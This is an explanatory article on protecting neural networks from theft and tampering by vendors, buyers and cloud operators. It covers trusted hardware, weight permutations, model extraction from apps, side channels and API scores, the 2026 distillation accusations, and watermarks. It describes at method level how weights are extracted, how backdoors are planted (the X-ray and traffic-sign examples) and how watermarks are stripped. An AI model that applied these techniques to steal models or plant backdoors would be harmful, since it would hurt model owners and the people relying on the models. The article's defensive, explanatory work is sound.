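# Protecting Neural Networks from Theft and Tampering by Untrusted Vendors and Operators

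## The parties, what each can see and what each can attack

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends mostly on a long list of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the program does a task well. *Identifying Appropriate Intellectual Property Protection Mechanisms for Machine Learning Models* (Lederer, Mayer and Rauber, 2023) attributes the expense of training to heavy computation, expertise in choosing the settings, and scarce or costly data. Copying a trained model costs almost nothing. A model with 100 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 200 gigabytes and fits on a portable drive. Model protection is the part of computer security that deals with this imbalance and with tampering. Anyone who can write to the file can change the model, and a changed model may behave exactly like the original on nearly every input.

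Both problems become serious once a model leaves the party that trained it. It may go to a customer under licence, to a cloud company that hosts it, or into a phone or camera that anybody can buy. *Intellectual Property Protection for Deep Learning Model and Dataset Intelligence* (Jiang, Gao and colleagues, 2024) surveys research from 2017 onward and divides the protections into proactive ones, which try to prevent misuse (by locking the model, for instance), and reactive ones, which help an owner prove a theft afterwards.

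### A licensed model on a rented server

Suppose a firm trains a neural network to read chest X-rays and licenses it to a hospital. The hospital lacks suitable hardware, so it runs the model on a server rented from a cloud company. The firm is the model's owner because it holds the rights. It is also the hospital's vendor, a term that covers anyone who supplies a model, a training service or a chip to someone else. The hospital is the buyer, and the cloud company is the operator because it controls the machine. If the hospital ran the model on its own computer, it would be both buyer and operator, as a phone's user is for the models on the phone.

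The firm worries that someone will copy its model and resell it, or alter it and damage the firm's reputation. The hospital worries that the firm may have supplied a model with a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a trigger is present. A trigger is a secret input feature with a response fixed in advance. For example, a small bright square in the corner of an X-ray could make the model report healthy lungs whatever the rest of the picture shows. The hospital also worries that the cloud company could quietly run a smaller, cheaper model in place of the one the hospital paid for.

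| Party | Sees, without special protection | Could do | Fears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm (owner, vendor) | Its own weights | Ship a backdoored or inferior model, or software that leaks the scans | Copying, resale, tampering |
| Hospital (buyer) | Scans, answers, and the weights if it receives a readable file | Copy the file, or train an imitation on the answers | A backdoor, a substituted model, leaked scans |
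| Cloud company (operator) | Everything in the server's memory | Copy, alter or swap the model; read the scans | Hostile code in what its customers run |

The operator can normally read a model's weights and inputs because it controls the machine that processes them. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) explains that a processor multiplies inputs by weights and so needs the actual values of both. Methods for computing on encrypted numbers exist, but the paper judges them too immature for the scale and speed that AI services require. Cohere, a language-model company, states in its *Security Model* that without special hardware protection, the infrastructure provider can read anything in the host's memory.

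*Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories*, by the chipmaker NVIDIA, calls this a three-way trust dilemma, because the operator cannot assume that the owner's software is harmless either. Until recently, the usual choice was between protecting the weights and protecting the buyer's data. An owner that keeps the model on its own servers and sells only answers makes the weights safer, but buyers have to send it their data. Buyers can keep their data in-house by downloading a model with open weights, but the owner of such a model has made its weights public. NVIDIA presents protected hardware, which it sells, as the way to secure both.

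That hardware provides a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-isolated area that the rest of the machine, including its operating system, should be unable to read or alter. It also provides attestation, a statement signed by the hardware about which software it is running and in what state. An owner can withhold the key to the weights until they receive a satisfactory statement.

Commercial versions of this arrangement now exist for frontier AI models. On 2 December 2026 Amazon's cloud division, AWS, and the AI company Anthropic announced that customers can run Anthropic's Claude models in their own data centres (Amazon, *AWS and Anthropic extend partnership to help even more organizations*, 2026). *AWS and Anthropic bring frontier AI to customers' on-premises environments* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that the customer supplies the site, AWS installs and operates the system, and the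 Turkish bank Akbank is an early user. AWS promises "zero operator access" to the customer's data, which addresses the bank's concern that AWS could read it. Anthropic faces a different risk because its models now run in someone else's building.

Such systems also require trust in parties that an ordinary server rental does not involve. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* includes a supplier of the protective software and an authority that releases the keys. The operator can still switch the machine off, which no encryption can prevent.

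### What is in the file, and who can read it

A network consists of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by its weights, adds up the results and a number called a bias, and passes the sum through a fixed function. A common choice is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The arrangement of layers is called the architecture. *SoK* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI on mobile devices, reports that the file that reaches a phone contains the architecture and weights, the format of inputs and outputs, and extras such as the list of labels.

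People often change these files for legitimate reasons. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on different data, usually in smaller steps; the hospital might do it to adapt the model to its own X-ray machines. Pruning removes weights or whole neurons that contribute little. Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits, for example 4 instead of 16, which saves memory but loses some precision. Huang and colleagues note that developers often prune and quantize models to fit them onto phones. A thief can do all three too, and the stolen file will then no longer match the original number for number, though it will keep most of its value.

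This limits what standard cryptography can do. A cryptographic hash is a short value computed from a file. Changing even one bit of the file changes the hash, and nobody can feasibly construct a second file with the same hash. Only the holder of a private key can produce a digital signature for a given file, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. Together, the hash and signature let the hospital confirm that it received exactly the file the firm released. They do little to help a firm recognise its model in a competitor's product, because one round of fine-tuning changes the hash.

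White-box access lets someone read a model's weights, while black-box access only lets them send inputs and read outputs. Jiang and colleagues describe selling models in both ways, as a full file or as query rights. A buyer with the full file can inspect the model, which buyers like, but can also copy it directly. In 2024, for example, an employee of an early customer of the French company Mistral leaked its language model miqu-1-70b to the public. A buyer with only query rights can still train a new model on the answers, which is called distillation. Both routes count as extraction, which means recovering a model's weights, or a working imitation of the model, without permission.

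The same distinction limits the owner after a theft. If the thief offers the copy as a paid service, the owner has only black-box access to it. Lederer and colleagues consider white-box access to a suspect's model often unrealistic, and say that ownership tests that need only the model's answers tend to be more popular for this reason.

### Four attacker profiles

How much harm a party can do depends on its access to the machine. *Toward Secure AI at the Edge* (Oesch, Weber et al., 2026) sorts attackers into four profiles. The paper is about models on drones, sensors and medical devices, but the profiles fit a rented server nearly as well.

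An A1 attacker, such as a competitor with an ordinary paid account, can choose inputs and observe the outputs that the device gives by design.

An A2 attacker controls an application, an operating system or a driver outside the trusted boundary, meaning the area the protection covers. The cloud company's administrators already have this control, and an intruder who steals an administrator's password gains it.

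An A3 attacker has physical possession of the device and can read its storage, connect to its debugging interfaces, and measure its power consumption or electromagnetic emissions while it computes. These measurements are a side channel, meaning they vary with the values inside the chip and can reveal keys or weights. The attacker can also attempt limited fault injection, which means disturbing the chip, for example by briefly lowering its supply voltage, to cause an error the attacker can exploit.

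An A4 attacker has a laboratory as well, and can strip the packaging off the chip and place probes on the circuits inside.

Oesch and colleagues warn against reading the profiles as a scale of increasing power. Software alone can trigger some faults, so an A2 attacker sometimes gets results that seem to need physical contact. An attacker who holds a device does not automatically control the trusted area inside it. At Akbank, AWS runs the system and the bank has the building, so software access and physical access belong to different parties. If a defence were tested only against software attacks, Anthropic would learn little about what someone in that building could do.

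Oesch and colleagues also ask anyone making a security claim to state the attacker's budget: the number of queries or measurements, the time and equipment, and the number of devices captured. Stating the budget matters most when many devices carry the same model, because an attack developed on one device may work on all the others.

A1 to A4 leave out the dishonest vendor, an attacker that a buyer has particular reason to consider. Oesch and colleagues assume in their main scenario that the owner and its release process are trustworthy, and they treat a compromised supply chain separately. A dishonest vendor needs no access to the hospital's server, because it had the weights before the hospital did. NVIDIA sets nearly the same limit, stating that its design does not protect against malicious software from the model provider, side channels or physical attack.

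### Goals that do not imply one another

"Secure" can mean several things here, and confusing them causes practical harm because a product that provides one can easily be sold as providing another. Confidentiality means nobody can read the weights without permission. Integrity means nobody has altered or replaced the model, its settings or its updates. Correct execution means a given answer came from running the right model on the right input, from beginning to end. Oesch and colleagues include these three in a longer list of goals that they describe as independent. Later in their paper, they discuss proof of ownership, the ability to show others that a suspect model is one's own, as the purpose of watermarks. A watermark is an identifying mark that the owner deliberately puts into a model.

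To keep its weights confidential, the firm encrypts them and the server decrypts them only inside a TEE, so neither the hospital nor the cloud company ever sees them. If a disgruntled engineer at the firm planted a backdoor before the encryption, the hospital now runs a backdoored model. The secrecy makes this worse, because the hospital cannot examine the weights for signs of trouble. The firm's digital signature doesn't help either, because the firm did release this file and the signature is valid.

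An intact stored file does not guarantee correct execution either. The cloud company could keep the right model on disk, pass a hash check every morning, and answer the hospital's requests with a cheaper model. Oesch and colleagues note more generally that even a trustworthy measurement is a snapshot, and does not show that a later computation used the measured model.

Slalom, a 2019 design by Florian Tramèr and Dan Boneh, shows that a system can verify execution without keeping the model's weights secret. A TEE sends the heavy arithmetic to a fast but untrusted processor and verifies the results. The buyer can rely on the answer, and the design can also keep the inputs private. But the untrusted processor needs the weights to do the multiplication, so the owner can't hide them from whoever controls that processor.

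Proof of ownership does not by itself prevent misuse. Lederer and colleagues call it a weak form of protection because the owner must first know of or suspect misuse and then get some access to the model. A cloud company that copied the X-ray model and used it only for internal research could go undetected for years, even if the model were watermarked.

In real attacks, one failure often makes the next one possible. Huang and colleagues describe an attacker who extracts a traffic-sign model from a mobile system, breaching its confidentiality, then adds a backdoor and puts the model back, breaching its integrity. A carefully made sticker on a real road sign then triggers the backdoor.

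### Rearranging the weights without changing the output

Most ways of recognising a model by its weights run into a basic fact about neural networks: very different lists of numbers can compute exactly the same thing. A function-preserving transformation is a rearrangement or rescaling of weights that leaves every output unchanged. Oesch and colleagues give the standard case, a hidden ReLU layer followed by an ordinary linear layer:

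h = ReLU(Wx + b),  z = Vh + c

Here x is the input, h holds the values of the hidden neurons, and z is the output. W and V are tables of weights; b and c are biases. Now take a permutation matrix P, which reorders the neurons, and a diagonal matrix D of positive numbers, which multiplies each neuron by its own factor. Replace the weights as follows:

W′ = DPW,  b′ = DPb,  V′ = VPᵀD⁻¹

ReLU treats each neuron separately, so reordering before it or after it makes no difference. For any positive number a, ReLU(ax) = a·ReLU(x), so positive scaling passes through as well. The new hidden values are therefore h′ = DPh. The next layer then undoes the change, because V′h′ = VPᵀD⁻¹DPh = Vh. (Pᵀ reverses the reordering and D⁻¹ divides by the same factors.)

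A network with two inputs, two hidden neurons and one output is small enough to check by hand. Suppose we swap the two hidden neurons and double the one that now comes first.

| | Original | Swapped, one doubled |
|---|---|---|
| First hidden neuron: weights; bias | (1, 2); −1 | (6, −2); 2 |
| Second hidden neuron: weights; bias | (3, −1); 1 | (1, 2); −1 |
| Output weights; bias | (4, 2); 1 | (1, 4); 1 |
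| Hidden values for input (2, 1) | (3, 6) | (12, 3) |
| Output | 4·3 + 2·6 + 1 = 25 | 1·12 + 4·3 + 1 = 25 |

The output weight of the doubled neuron has been halved from 2 to 1, which cancels the doubling. For the input (0, 2), the doubled neuron's sum is negative (−1 in the original, −2 after doubling), so ReLU turns it into zero in both versions and both outputs are 13. Compared position by position, eight of the nine numbers that define this network have changed, and only the final bias is the same. A layer of n neurons can be ordered in n! ways, so even ten neurons allow 3,628,800 arrangements before any scaling.

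*Beyond Scalar Probes* (2026) notes that rescaling does not work on the output layer, because no later layer can compensate. Oesch and colleagues note that positive scaling also fails for some other activation functions, including GELU, sigmoid and ReLU6. Networks built on tanh do allow a neuron's sign to flip, one of the symmetries listed in *Investigating the Effect of Misalignment on Membership Privacy in the White-box Setting* (2023). On real hardware, rounding and overflow can break the exact equality, especially in quantized models.

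A thief with white-box access can apply the transformation without training data or any loss of accuracy, and it defeats any test that checks for particular numbers in particular places. According to *Why Neural Structural Obfuscation Can't Kill White-Box Watermarks for Good!* (2026), most methods for extracting a watermark from the weights read fixed positions. Li, Wang and Zhu (2021) had already warned in *Fostering the Robustness of White-Box Deep Neural Network Watermarks by Neuron Alignment* that reordering neurons invalidates such watermarks "effortlessly", and proposed restoring the neurons' order before reading the watermark.

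*MeMark* (2026) reports measurements from a spiking network, whose neurons send pulses when an internal charge passes a threshold. Reordering the neurons changed the network's raw output scores by at most 2.9 × 10⁻⁶, but it moved the mark to a different place in the model, so the owner's key no longer pointed to the right neurons. Rescaling was less harmless in this kind of network, where it changed the scores by as much as 5.1 without a matching change to the threshold.

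Defenders can use the same algebra. Oesch and colleagues discuss a device that rearranges its weights at every start, or even for every input, so that an A3 attacker cannot simply average many power measurements of the same calculation. They are cautious about the benefit because the values are moved but not hidden, and an attacker who only sends queries sees no difference. Rearranging the weights also complicates integrity checks. If the weights change at every start, so does their hash, and a simple comparison cannot distinguish rearranged weights from a replaced model. Oesch and colleagues suggest vouching for the approved source model and rearranging code instead, but they consider this an open research problem.

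## How a model is copied from a device or through its answers

A phone's owner can copy anything an app stores on the phone, and many apps store a model there. A thief who cannot use the stored file may still read the model from memory while it runs, or measure the chip that runs it. Someone without a device can buy an account with an online service and use its answers to copy the model.

### Files left in apps and models read from memory

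An Android app comes as a compressed package that anyone can unpack. Developers often put the model in the package's assets folder with their AI software's usual file extension, such as .tflite for Google's LiteRT. Huang and colleagues describe one tool that steals models by scanning this folder for known extensions. Another tool, ModelXRay, also searches for terms such as "LSTM" and "CNN", the names of two common architectures.

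Zhichuang Sun and colleagues built ModelXRay to study 46,753 popular apps from US and Chinese app markets (*Mind Your Weight(s)*, 2021). They found 1,468 apps that ran machine learning on the phone, and 41% of these had no protection for their models.

Encryption did not protect most of the others, because an app has to decrypt its model before running it. A second tool, ModelXtractor, instruments the app to find where in memory the AI software loads the decrypted model, and copies the model from there. Sun and colleagues extracted models from 66% of the protected apps they tested this way. If that rate held for every protected app in the study, a thief could have taken models from about 80% of all the machine-learning apps.

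Those figures are now five years old, and the tools have improved since. Huang and colleagues report that DeMistify automates the whole job for large numbers of apps by analyzing each app's code and monitoring the app while it runs. Some developers compile the model into machine code so that no model file remains. REDLC works backwards from the compiled program to a model that the thief can train further.

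Even so, the same survey calls model theft "far from trivial" in practice. Some developers write their own encryption or AI software, so generic tools fail to recognise or decrypt the model. Thieves may have a complete copy of the model and still be unable to run it. But they have plenty of time, because they can carry out these attacks on their own phones, without access to anyone else's.

*Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 71 papers from 2019 to 2025 and found that half of the proposed defences dealt with intellectual property, compared with about a quarter of the attacks. One common proposal is to decrypt the weights only inside a TEE. This stops other software from reading them, but the chip still draws power and gives off radio signals as it computes.

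### Measuring the chip while it computes

On many chips, power consumption rises slightly with the number of ones in the binary form of the value being handled. Suppose an attacker knows the inputs and wants to tell whether a secret weight is 3 or 5. The chip multiplies each input by the weight, so the attacker can calculate how many ones each product would contain for either weight. The power readings in this example are invented.

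| Input | Ones in the product if the weight is 3 | Ones in the product if the weight is 5 | Power reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2.1 |
| 3 | 2 | 4 | 1.9 |
| 5 | 4 | 3 | 4.2 |
| 7 | 3 | 3 | 2.9 |

The readings rise and fall with the column for 3, so 3 is the better guess. A weight of 6 would fit equally well, because doubling a binary number only shifts its digits. The attacker can tell 3 from 6 by looking at a later step, such as the addition that follows the multiplication. A real attack tests every possible value of one weight, picks the value whose predictions correlate best with the readings, and moves on to the next weight.

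Real readings are far noisier, so an attacker needs many more of them. Mangard, Oswald and Popp's textbook *Power Analysis Attacks* (2007) gives a rule of thumb that picking out the right guess with high confidence takes about 28/ρ² measurements, where ρ is the correlation between the right guess's predictions and the readings. A correlation of 0.1 calls for about 2,800 measurements. If a defender makes the signal ten times fainter, the correlation drops to about 0.01 and the attacker needs about 280,000 measurements, a hundred times as many.

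Horváth and colleagues applied this method to a commercial product in *BarraCUDA* (2025). They held an electromagnetic probe near an NVIDIA Jetson Nano, a small computer with a graphics processor, and recovered weights of real image-recognition networks.

Finding a network's architecture alone is easier than recovering its weights too. In *TPUXtract* (2025), Kurian, Dubey and colleagues measured the electromagnetic emissions of Google's Edge TPU, an AI chip for small devices. They worked through the network one layer at a time, comparing the signal from the target with signals from candidate layers until they found a match. This gave them the type, size and other settings of each layer with 99.91% accuracy. They did not get the weights, so a thief would still have to train the copy.

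Timing can also reveal a model's architecture, and the attacker only needs to run a program on the same processor. Huang and colleagues describe DeepCache, which uses a technique called Prime+Probe. The spying program fills the processor's cache, a small and fast memory, with its own data. After the model runs, the program times how long that data takes to read back. A slow read means the model pushed that data out of the cache, and the pattern of slow reads shows which operations the model performed.

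Defences against measurement add substantial overhead. Masking splits each secret value into random shares so that no single reading depends on the whole value. Oesch and colleagues cite masked designs in which a combined measure of chip area and delay was 4.7 to 5.4 times that of the unprotected version. Shuffling, which runs the operations in a random order, adds less overhead, but researchers have recovered the random order from the same kind of measurements.

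### What output scores reveal

An attacker with black-box access can sometimes work out weights exactly, provided the service returns precise numbers. With the two-neuron network from the previous section, for example, the attacker can hold the second input at 0 and raise the first from 0 in steps of one half. The outputs are 3, 6, 9, 14 and 19, rising by 3 per step until the first input reaches 1 and by 5 per step after that.

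The bend is where the first hidden neuron's sum turns positive and its ReLU switches on. There, the slope along the first input jumps from 6 to 10 per unit, a change of 4. The attacker then makes tiny changes to the second input on either side of the bend and finds slopes of −2 and 6, a change of 8. The two jumps have a ratio of 1 to 2, the same as the neuron's weights (1, 2). The position of the bend gives the bias, −1. Because rescaling leaves the outputs unchanged, the attacker cannot tell whether the original weights were (1, 2) or (10, 20), but the copy works either way.

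Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov scaled up this idea in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2020). They recovered a digit-recognition network with 100,000 weights in under an hour, using about three million queries, and their copy's outputs matched the original's to within 2⁻²⁵ on every input. A modern language model has far too many layers and weights for this attack, but its last layer is vulnerable to a different one.

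A language model reads a prompt and gives a score to every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary. The last layer computes the scores as z = Wh, where h is a list of hidden values whose length is the model's hidden width. W has one row per token and one column per hidden value, so every list of scores is a weighted sum of the columns of W. If the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens and h has only 1,024 values, the 50,000 scores cannot all vary independently.

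Take a toy model with four tokens, A to D. An attacker sends three prompts and records the scores.

| Prompt | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Second | 1 | 3 | 4 | −2 |
| Third | 3 | −1 | 2 | 4 |

In every row, C equals A plus B, and D equals A minus B. Only two of the four scores are independent, so the hidden width is 2. A standard calculation called singular value decomposition can find such relations among thousands of tokens. It breaks a table into independent patterns and measures the size of each one, called its singular value. For this table the values are 6.71, 5.48 and 0, and the number of non-zero values is the width. The attacker must send more prompts than the width, because two prompts can reveal at most two patterns. On a real model, rounding keeps the surplus values slightly above zero, so the attacker looks for a sudden drop in the values.

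The decomposition also recovers W, up to an unknown mixing of its columns. For any invertible matrix G, WG and G⁻¹h produce the same scores as W and h, so an attacker cannot tell from the scores alone which pair the model uses.

Commercial services complicated the attack by showing scores for only the few most likely tokens. But some also let customers raise or lower the score of any token they chose. An attacker could raise an unlikely token's score by a large amount, read the score once the token appeared among the top few, and subtract the amount added. Repeating this for other tokens gave the attacker the rest of the scores.

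In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini, Paleka and colleagues extracted the whole last layer of two live OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage, through their answers. This cost under $20 and showed that the models had hidden widths of 1,024 and 2,048. They also found the exact width of the larger gpt-3.5-turbo, but did not publish it, and estimated that extracting its last layer would cost under $2,000. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta independently estimated that width at about 4,096 in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024).

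OpenAI and Google both changed their services in response. One defence that Carlini, Paleka and colleagues suggested was to stop customers from combining the bonus with visible scores. This makes the attack more expensive but still possible, because an attacker can estimate a token's score by trying bonuses of different sizes and noting which ones make the model output that token. The attack recovers only the model's last layer and a fact about its design, which isn't enough to run the model.

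### Distillation and the accusations of 2026

Distillation lets an attacker build a working model without obtaining any of the original weights. The attacker trains a new model, called the student, on the answers of the target model, called the teacher. The student can have a different architecture, and the attacker needs only an ordinary account. Developers also use distillation legitimately, for example to make small, cheap versions of their own models.

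In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese AI companies of distilling Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic counted over 13 million exchanges by MiniMax, 3.4 million by Moonshot AI and 150,000 by DeepSeek. Some prompts asked Claude to grade answers against a set of criteria, so that its grades could be used to train another model. When Anthropic released a new model during the MiniMax campaign, nearly half of MiniMax's traffic moved to it within 24 hours.

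Anthropic based its attributions on internet addresses, payment patterns and data attached to the requests, and said that some of this data matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It also said that in some cases industry partners had seen the same actors on their own platforms. Outsiders cannot check most of this because Anthropic holds the records. Anthropic also competes with the companies it accused. None of the three companies had replied when TechInformed reported the accusations.

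eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* reports that Anthropic, in a letter of 10 June to two US senators, attributed 28.8 million exchanges with Claude between 22 April and 5 June to actors linked to Alibaba's AI laboratory. The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* reports that in September Anthropic put Alibaba's total for May to July at over 151 million. The two periods overlap, so the totals cannot be added together.

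The US government made the same accusation on 8 September 2026, when the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI published a joint cybersecurity advisory about distillation by Chinese companies. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) calls it the government's "most detailed public accounting to date". The agencies allege that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok from late 2024 onward, "likely with Chinese government awareness". They also allege that distillation is the core of how these companies develop models.

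The advisory makes claims about which US models each company used and which skills it wanted. For DeepSeek and Moonshot, it doesn't include the account records or query logs that would let a reader check those claims.

Some entries are also odd. The agencies say that DeepSeek used Claude 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to train its R1 and V3 models between late 2024 and mid-2025. But DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, a month before Claude 3.7 came out, and Sonnet 4.5 did not come out until that September. DeepSeek kept releasing new versions of V3 during 2025, which may explain part of the list, though not the dates. Moonshot's list includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI gives away under a licence that permits reuse. These oddities do not clear the companies, but they are a reason to be careful with individual entries.

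China's government rejected the advisory the next day. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) quotes the commerce ministry calling the claims groundless and without legal basis. The ministry called distillation common practice, said that some US companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese firms. According to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026), the foreign ministry told reporters that China's progress came from its own technological strength. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI did not immediately respond to a request for comment for that story.

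The most specific rebuttal came earlier and concerned Moonshot's Kimi K3. In July the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said that Moonshot had drawn on Anthropic's Claude Fable to develop K3. According to Wallstreetcn's *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*, Moonshot employee Randy Xia replied that Fable came out on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, so Moonshot would have had 15 days to research, distil, train and release a frontier model. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, reported that outside researchers saw no evidence for the claim and that some pointed to K3's technical innovations.

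Xia's timeline is weaker than it looks, because Anthropic restricted Fable 5 on 12 June, according to eWeek, so some people must have had access to it before July. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) adds that one illicit distillation case between December 2025 and August 2026 involved its Fable or Mythos-class models. That would fit the accusation, but it does not show how much of K3's ability came from Claude, which is harder to establish. The number of exchanges does not show this either, because a company can collect millions of answers and still owe most of its model's quality to its own work.

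### Defences against distillation

To detect distillation, providers mostly rely on monitoring accounts. A single distillation prompt looks harmless, so Anthropic searches for variations of the same prompt that arrive tens of thousands of times from many accounts and target one narrow skill. Shared payment methods and synchronised timing are further clues. The NSA, CISA and FBI also advise providers to look for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance, and for subscriptions whose usage is out of proportion to their price.

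Limiting each account's usage does little by itself to stop distillation. Anthropic's June figures for Alibaba average about 26 exchanges per account per day, which a busy programmer could exceed. At the later peak of nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, the average was around 850, which is much easier to notice. Proxy services help distillers keep each account's usage low. Anthropic found one network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, mixed distillation with unrelated customers' requests, and replaced accounts as they were banned. Because such networks also buy access through cloud platforms, a provider depends on those platforms to share what they see.

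Distillers may also have found a way to make their queries harder to detect. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data* reports Anthropic's claim that Chinese laboratories forwarded their customers' prompts to Claude and passed off the answers as their own. Real customers ask about many different things, so this traffic would lack the repetition used to detect distillation.

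It is hard to say how well monitoring works. Anthropic announced stronger detection in February and reported far more distillation by September. Better detection could explain some of the reported increase, but it did not stop a determined company from collecting over a hundred million answers.

Hiding the model's reasoning is another defence. Many recent models write out long working before they answer, and a student learns more from the working than from the answer alone. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* suggests that fear of distillation is the likely reason Google's Gemini quickly switched from showing users its reasoning to hiding it. Distillers can get around this. Anthropic says that DeepSeek gave Claude a finished answer and asked it to imagine and write out the reasoning behind it. The result may differ from Claude's original working, but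 a student can still train on the step-by-step text.

The US agencies recommend the more aggressive step of altering the answers sent to suspected distillers so that they are less useful for training. Savani, Trockman and colleagues built a version of this in *Antidistillation Sampling* (2025). Their method uses a stand-in student model to estimate which words would do most harm to a model trained on them, then makes the teacher model more likely to choose those words, in a way meant to keep its answers correct. A provider that suspects the wrong account would be selling tampered answers to an honest customer. The NSA, CISA and FBI also report that distillers already run quality checks to detect such countermeasures.

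If prevention fails, a watermark in the text may at least show what happened. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best-known kind. Before each token, a secret key and the preceding text divide the vocabulary into "green" and "red" tokens, and the model slightly raises the scores of the green ones. Readers notice nothing, but someone with the key can count the green tokens. If a fraction γ of the vocabulary is green and a text of T tokens contains g green ones, the test statistic is

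z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

A student trained on such text picks up a weaker form of the same preference. Suppose half the vocabulary is green and the student chooses green tokens 52% of the time. In 100 tokens, this is indistinguishable from chance (z = 0.4). In 10,000 tokens, the owner would count about 5,200 green ones instead of the 5,000 expected by chance, giving z = 4, which an unmarked model would reach about three times in 100,000. Sander, Fernandez and colleagues confirmed the effect in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024). When they could read the student's weights, they detected the watermark with a false-alarm probability below 1 in 100,000, even though only 5% of the training text carried it.

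No one tried to remove the watermark from those students. In *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?* (2025), Pan, Liu and colleagues tested two ways of removing it, using several pairs of models and several watermarking schemes. The first was to rewrite the teacher's answers before training. Rewriting that targeted the watermark's word preferences removed the inherited mark completely, but the student learned less from the altered text. The second left the training unchanged. The attacker compared the student's word preferences before and after distillation, estimated the bias it had inherited, and cancelled that bias whenever the student generated text. This also removed the mark completely, needed little extra computation, and let the student keep what it had learned.

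## Ownership evidence in the weights

A copied model file contains all of the owner's weights, unlike a student model made by distillation, which contains none. This gives the owner much more to work with, provided the owner can read the suspect's file. That is easy if the thief publishes the weights, but otherwise it usually requires going to court. *Rethinking White-Box Watermarks on Deep Learning Models under Neural Structural Obfuscation* (Yan, Pan and colleagues, 2023) describes the expected order, in which the owner first collects evidence by querying the suspect's service and then gets access to the weights through law enforcement.

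An owner with access to the model file can look for a watermark that it added before release, or for a fingerprint, which is a trait that the model had anyway.

### A secret message in one layer

Yusuke Uchida and colleagues published the first watermark for a network's weights in 2017. The owner picks one layer of the network and trains it so that a string of bits, such as an encoded company name, can be read from its weights with a secret key. Nagai, Uchida and colleagues extended the work and attacked their own scheme in several ways in *Digital Watermarking for Deep Neural Networks* (2018).

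The scheme suits the convolutional layers of image networks. Each of these layers slides small grids of weights, called filters, across the picture. The owner averages all the filters in a layer, position by position, to get a single list of numbers w. This list had 576 entries in one of the layers that Nagai and colleagues marked. The owner uses an average because a layer's filters can be in any order, and the order doesn't affect the average.

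The key is a table X of random numbers, with one row for each bit of the message and one column for each entry of w. To read bit j, the owner multiplies each entry of w by the matching entry in row j and adds up the results. The bit is 1 if the sum is zero or more, and 0 if it is negative:

b_j = 1 if Σ_i X_ji w_i ≥ 0, otherwise 0

Suppose w has only four entries, (0.3, −0.2, 0.5, 0.1), and the row of X for this bit is (1.2, 0.4, −0.9, 0.7). The sum is 0.36 − 0.08 − 0.45 + 0.07 = −0.10, so the bit is 0.

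If the owner wants a 1 here, training has to push the sum above zero. Training normally adjusts the weights to reduce the network's error on its task, E₀. The owner adds a second term that penalises wrong bits:

E = E₀ + λE_R

E_R = −Σ_j [b_j log y_j + (1 − b_j) log(1 − y_j)], where y_j = σ(Σ_i X_ji w_i)

The function σ(s) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ) turns any sum into a number between 0 and 1. E_R is the cross-entropy, a standard penalty that is small when y_j is close to the desired bit. The number λ sets how much the message counts relative to the task, and Nagai and colleagues used 0.01.

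In the example, y is σ(−0.10) = 0.475, and the penalty when the intended bit is 1 is −log 0.475 = 0.74. Training reduces this penalty by keeping the key fixed and moving each weight in proportion to its key entry times the shortfall, 1 − 0.475 = 0.525. With a step size of 0.1, the weights become (0.363, −0.179, 0.453, 0.137). The sum is now 0.05, so the bit reads 1, though no weight has moved by more than 0.063.

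Nagai and colleagues embedded a 256-bit message in a network that sorts the small photographs of the CIFAR-10 collection into ten classes. The marked network got 7.97% of the test pictures wrong and an unmarked one 8.04%, so the message did not measurably reduce accuracy. They attribute this to large networks having many equally good settings of the weights, with the extra term only steering training towards one that encodes the message. When they wrote the message into an already trained network instead, the error had risen to 10.57% by the time every bit was correct.

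Nagai and colleagues also tried keys that tied each bit to a single weight or to the difference between two. Both raised the error slightly and left visible bumps in the distribution of the weights, which would let a thief see that the layer was marked. A random key, which spreads each bit over the whole list, left no such trace.

An unmarked network would match each bit about half the time, so the chance of matching all 256 is one in 2²⁵⁶, or roughly one in 10⁷⁷. This holds only if the owner fixed the key X before seeing the suspect's model, because someone who chooses X afterwards can extract any message from any network.

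All 256 bits of the message survived fine-tuning, both on the original pictures and on a different collection. They also survived when Nagai and colleagues set the smallest 65% of the layer's weights to zero, and at 80% only 2 bits were wrong. Small weights add little to the sums, so removing them rarely changes a sum's sign. Distillation, however, erased the message completely.

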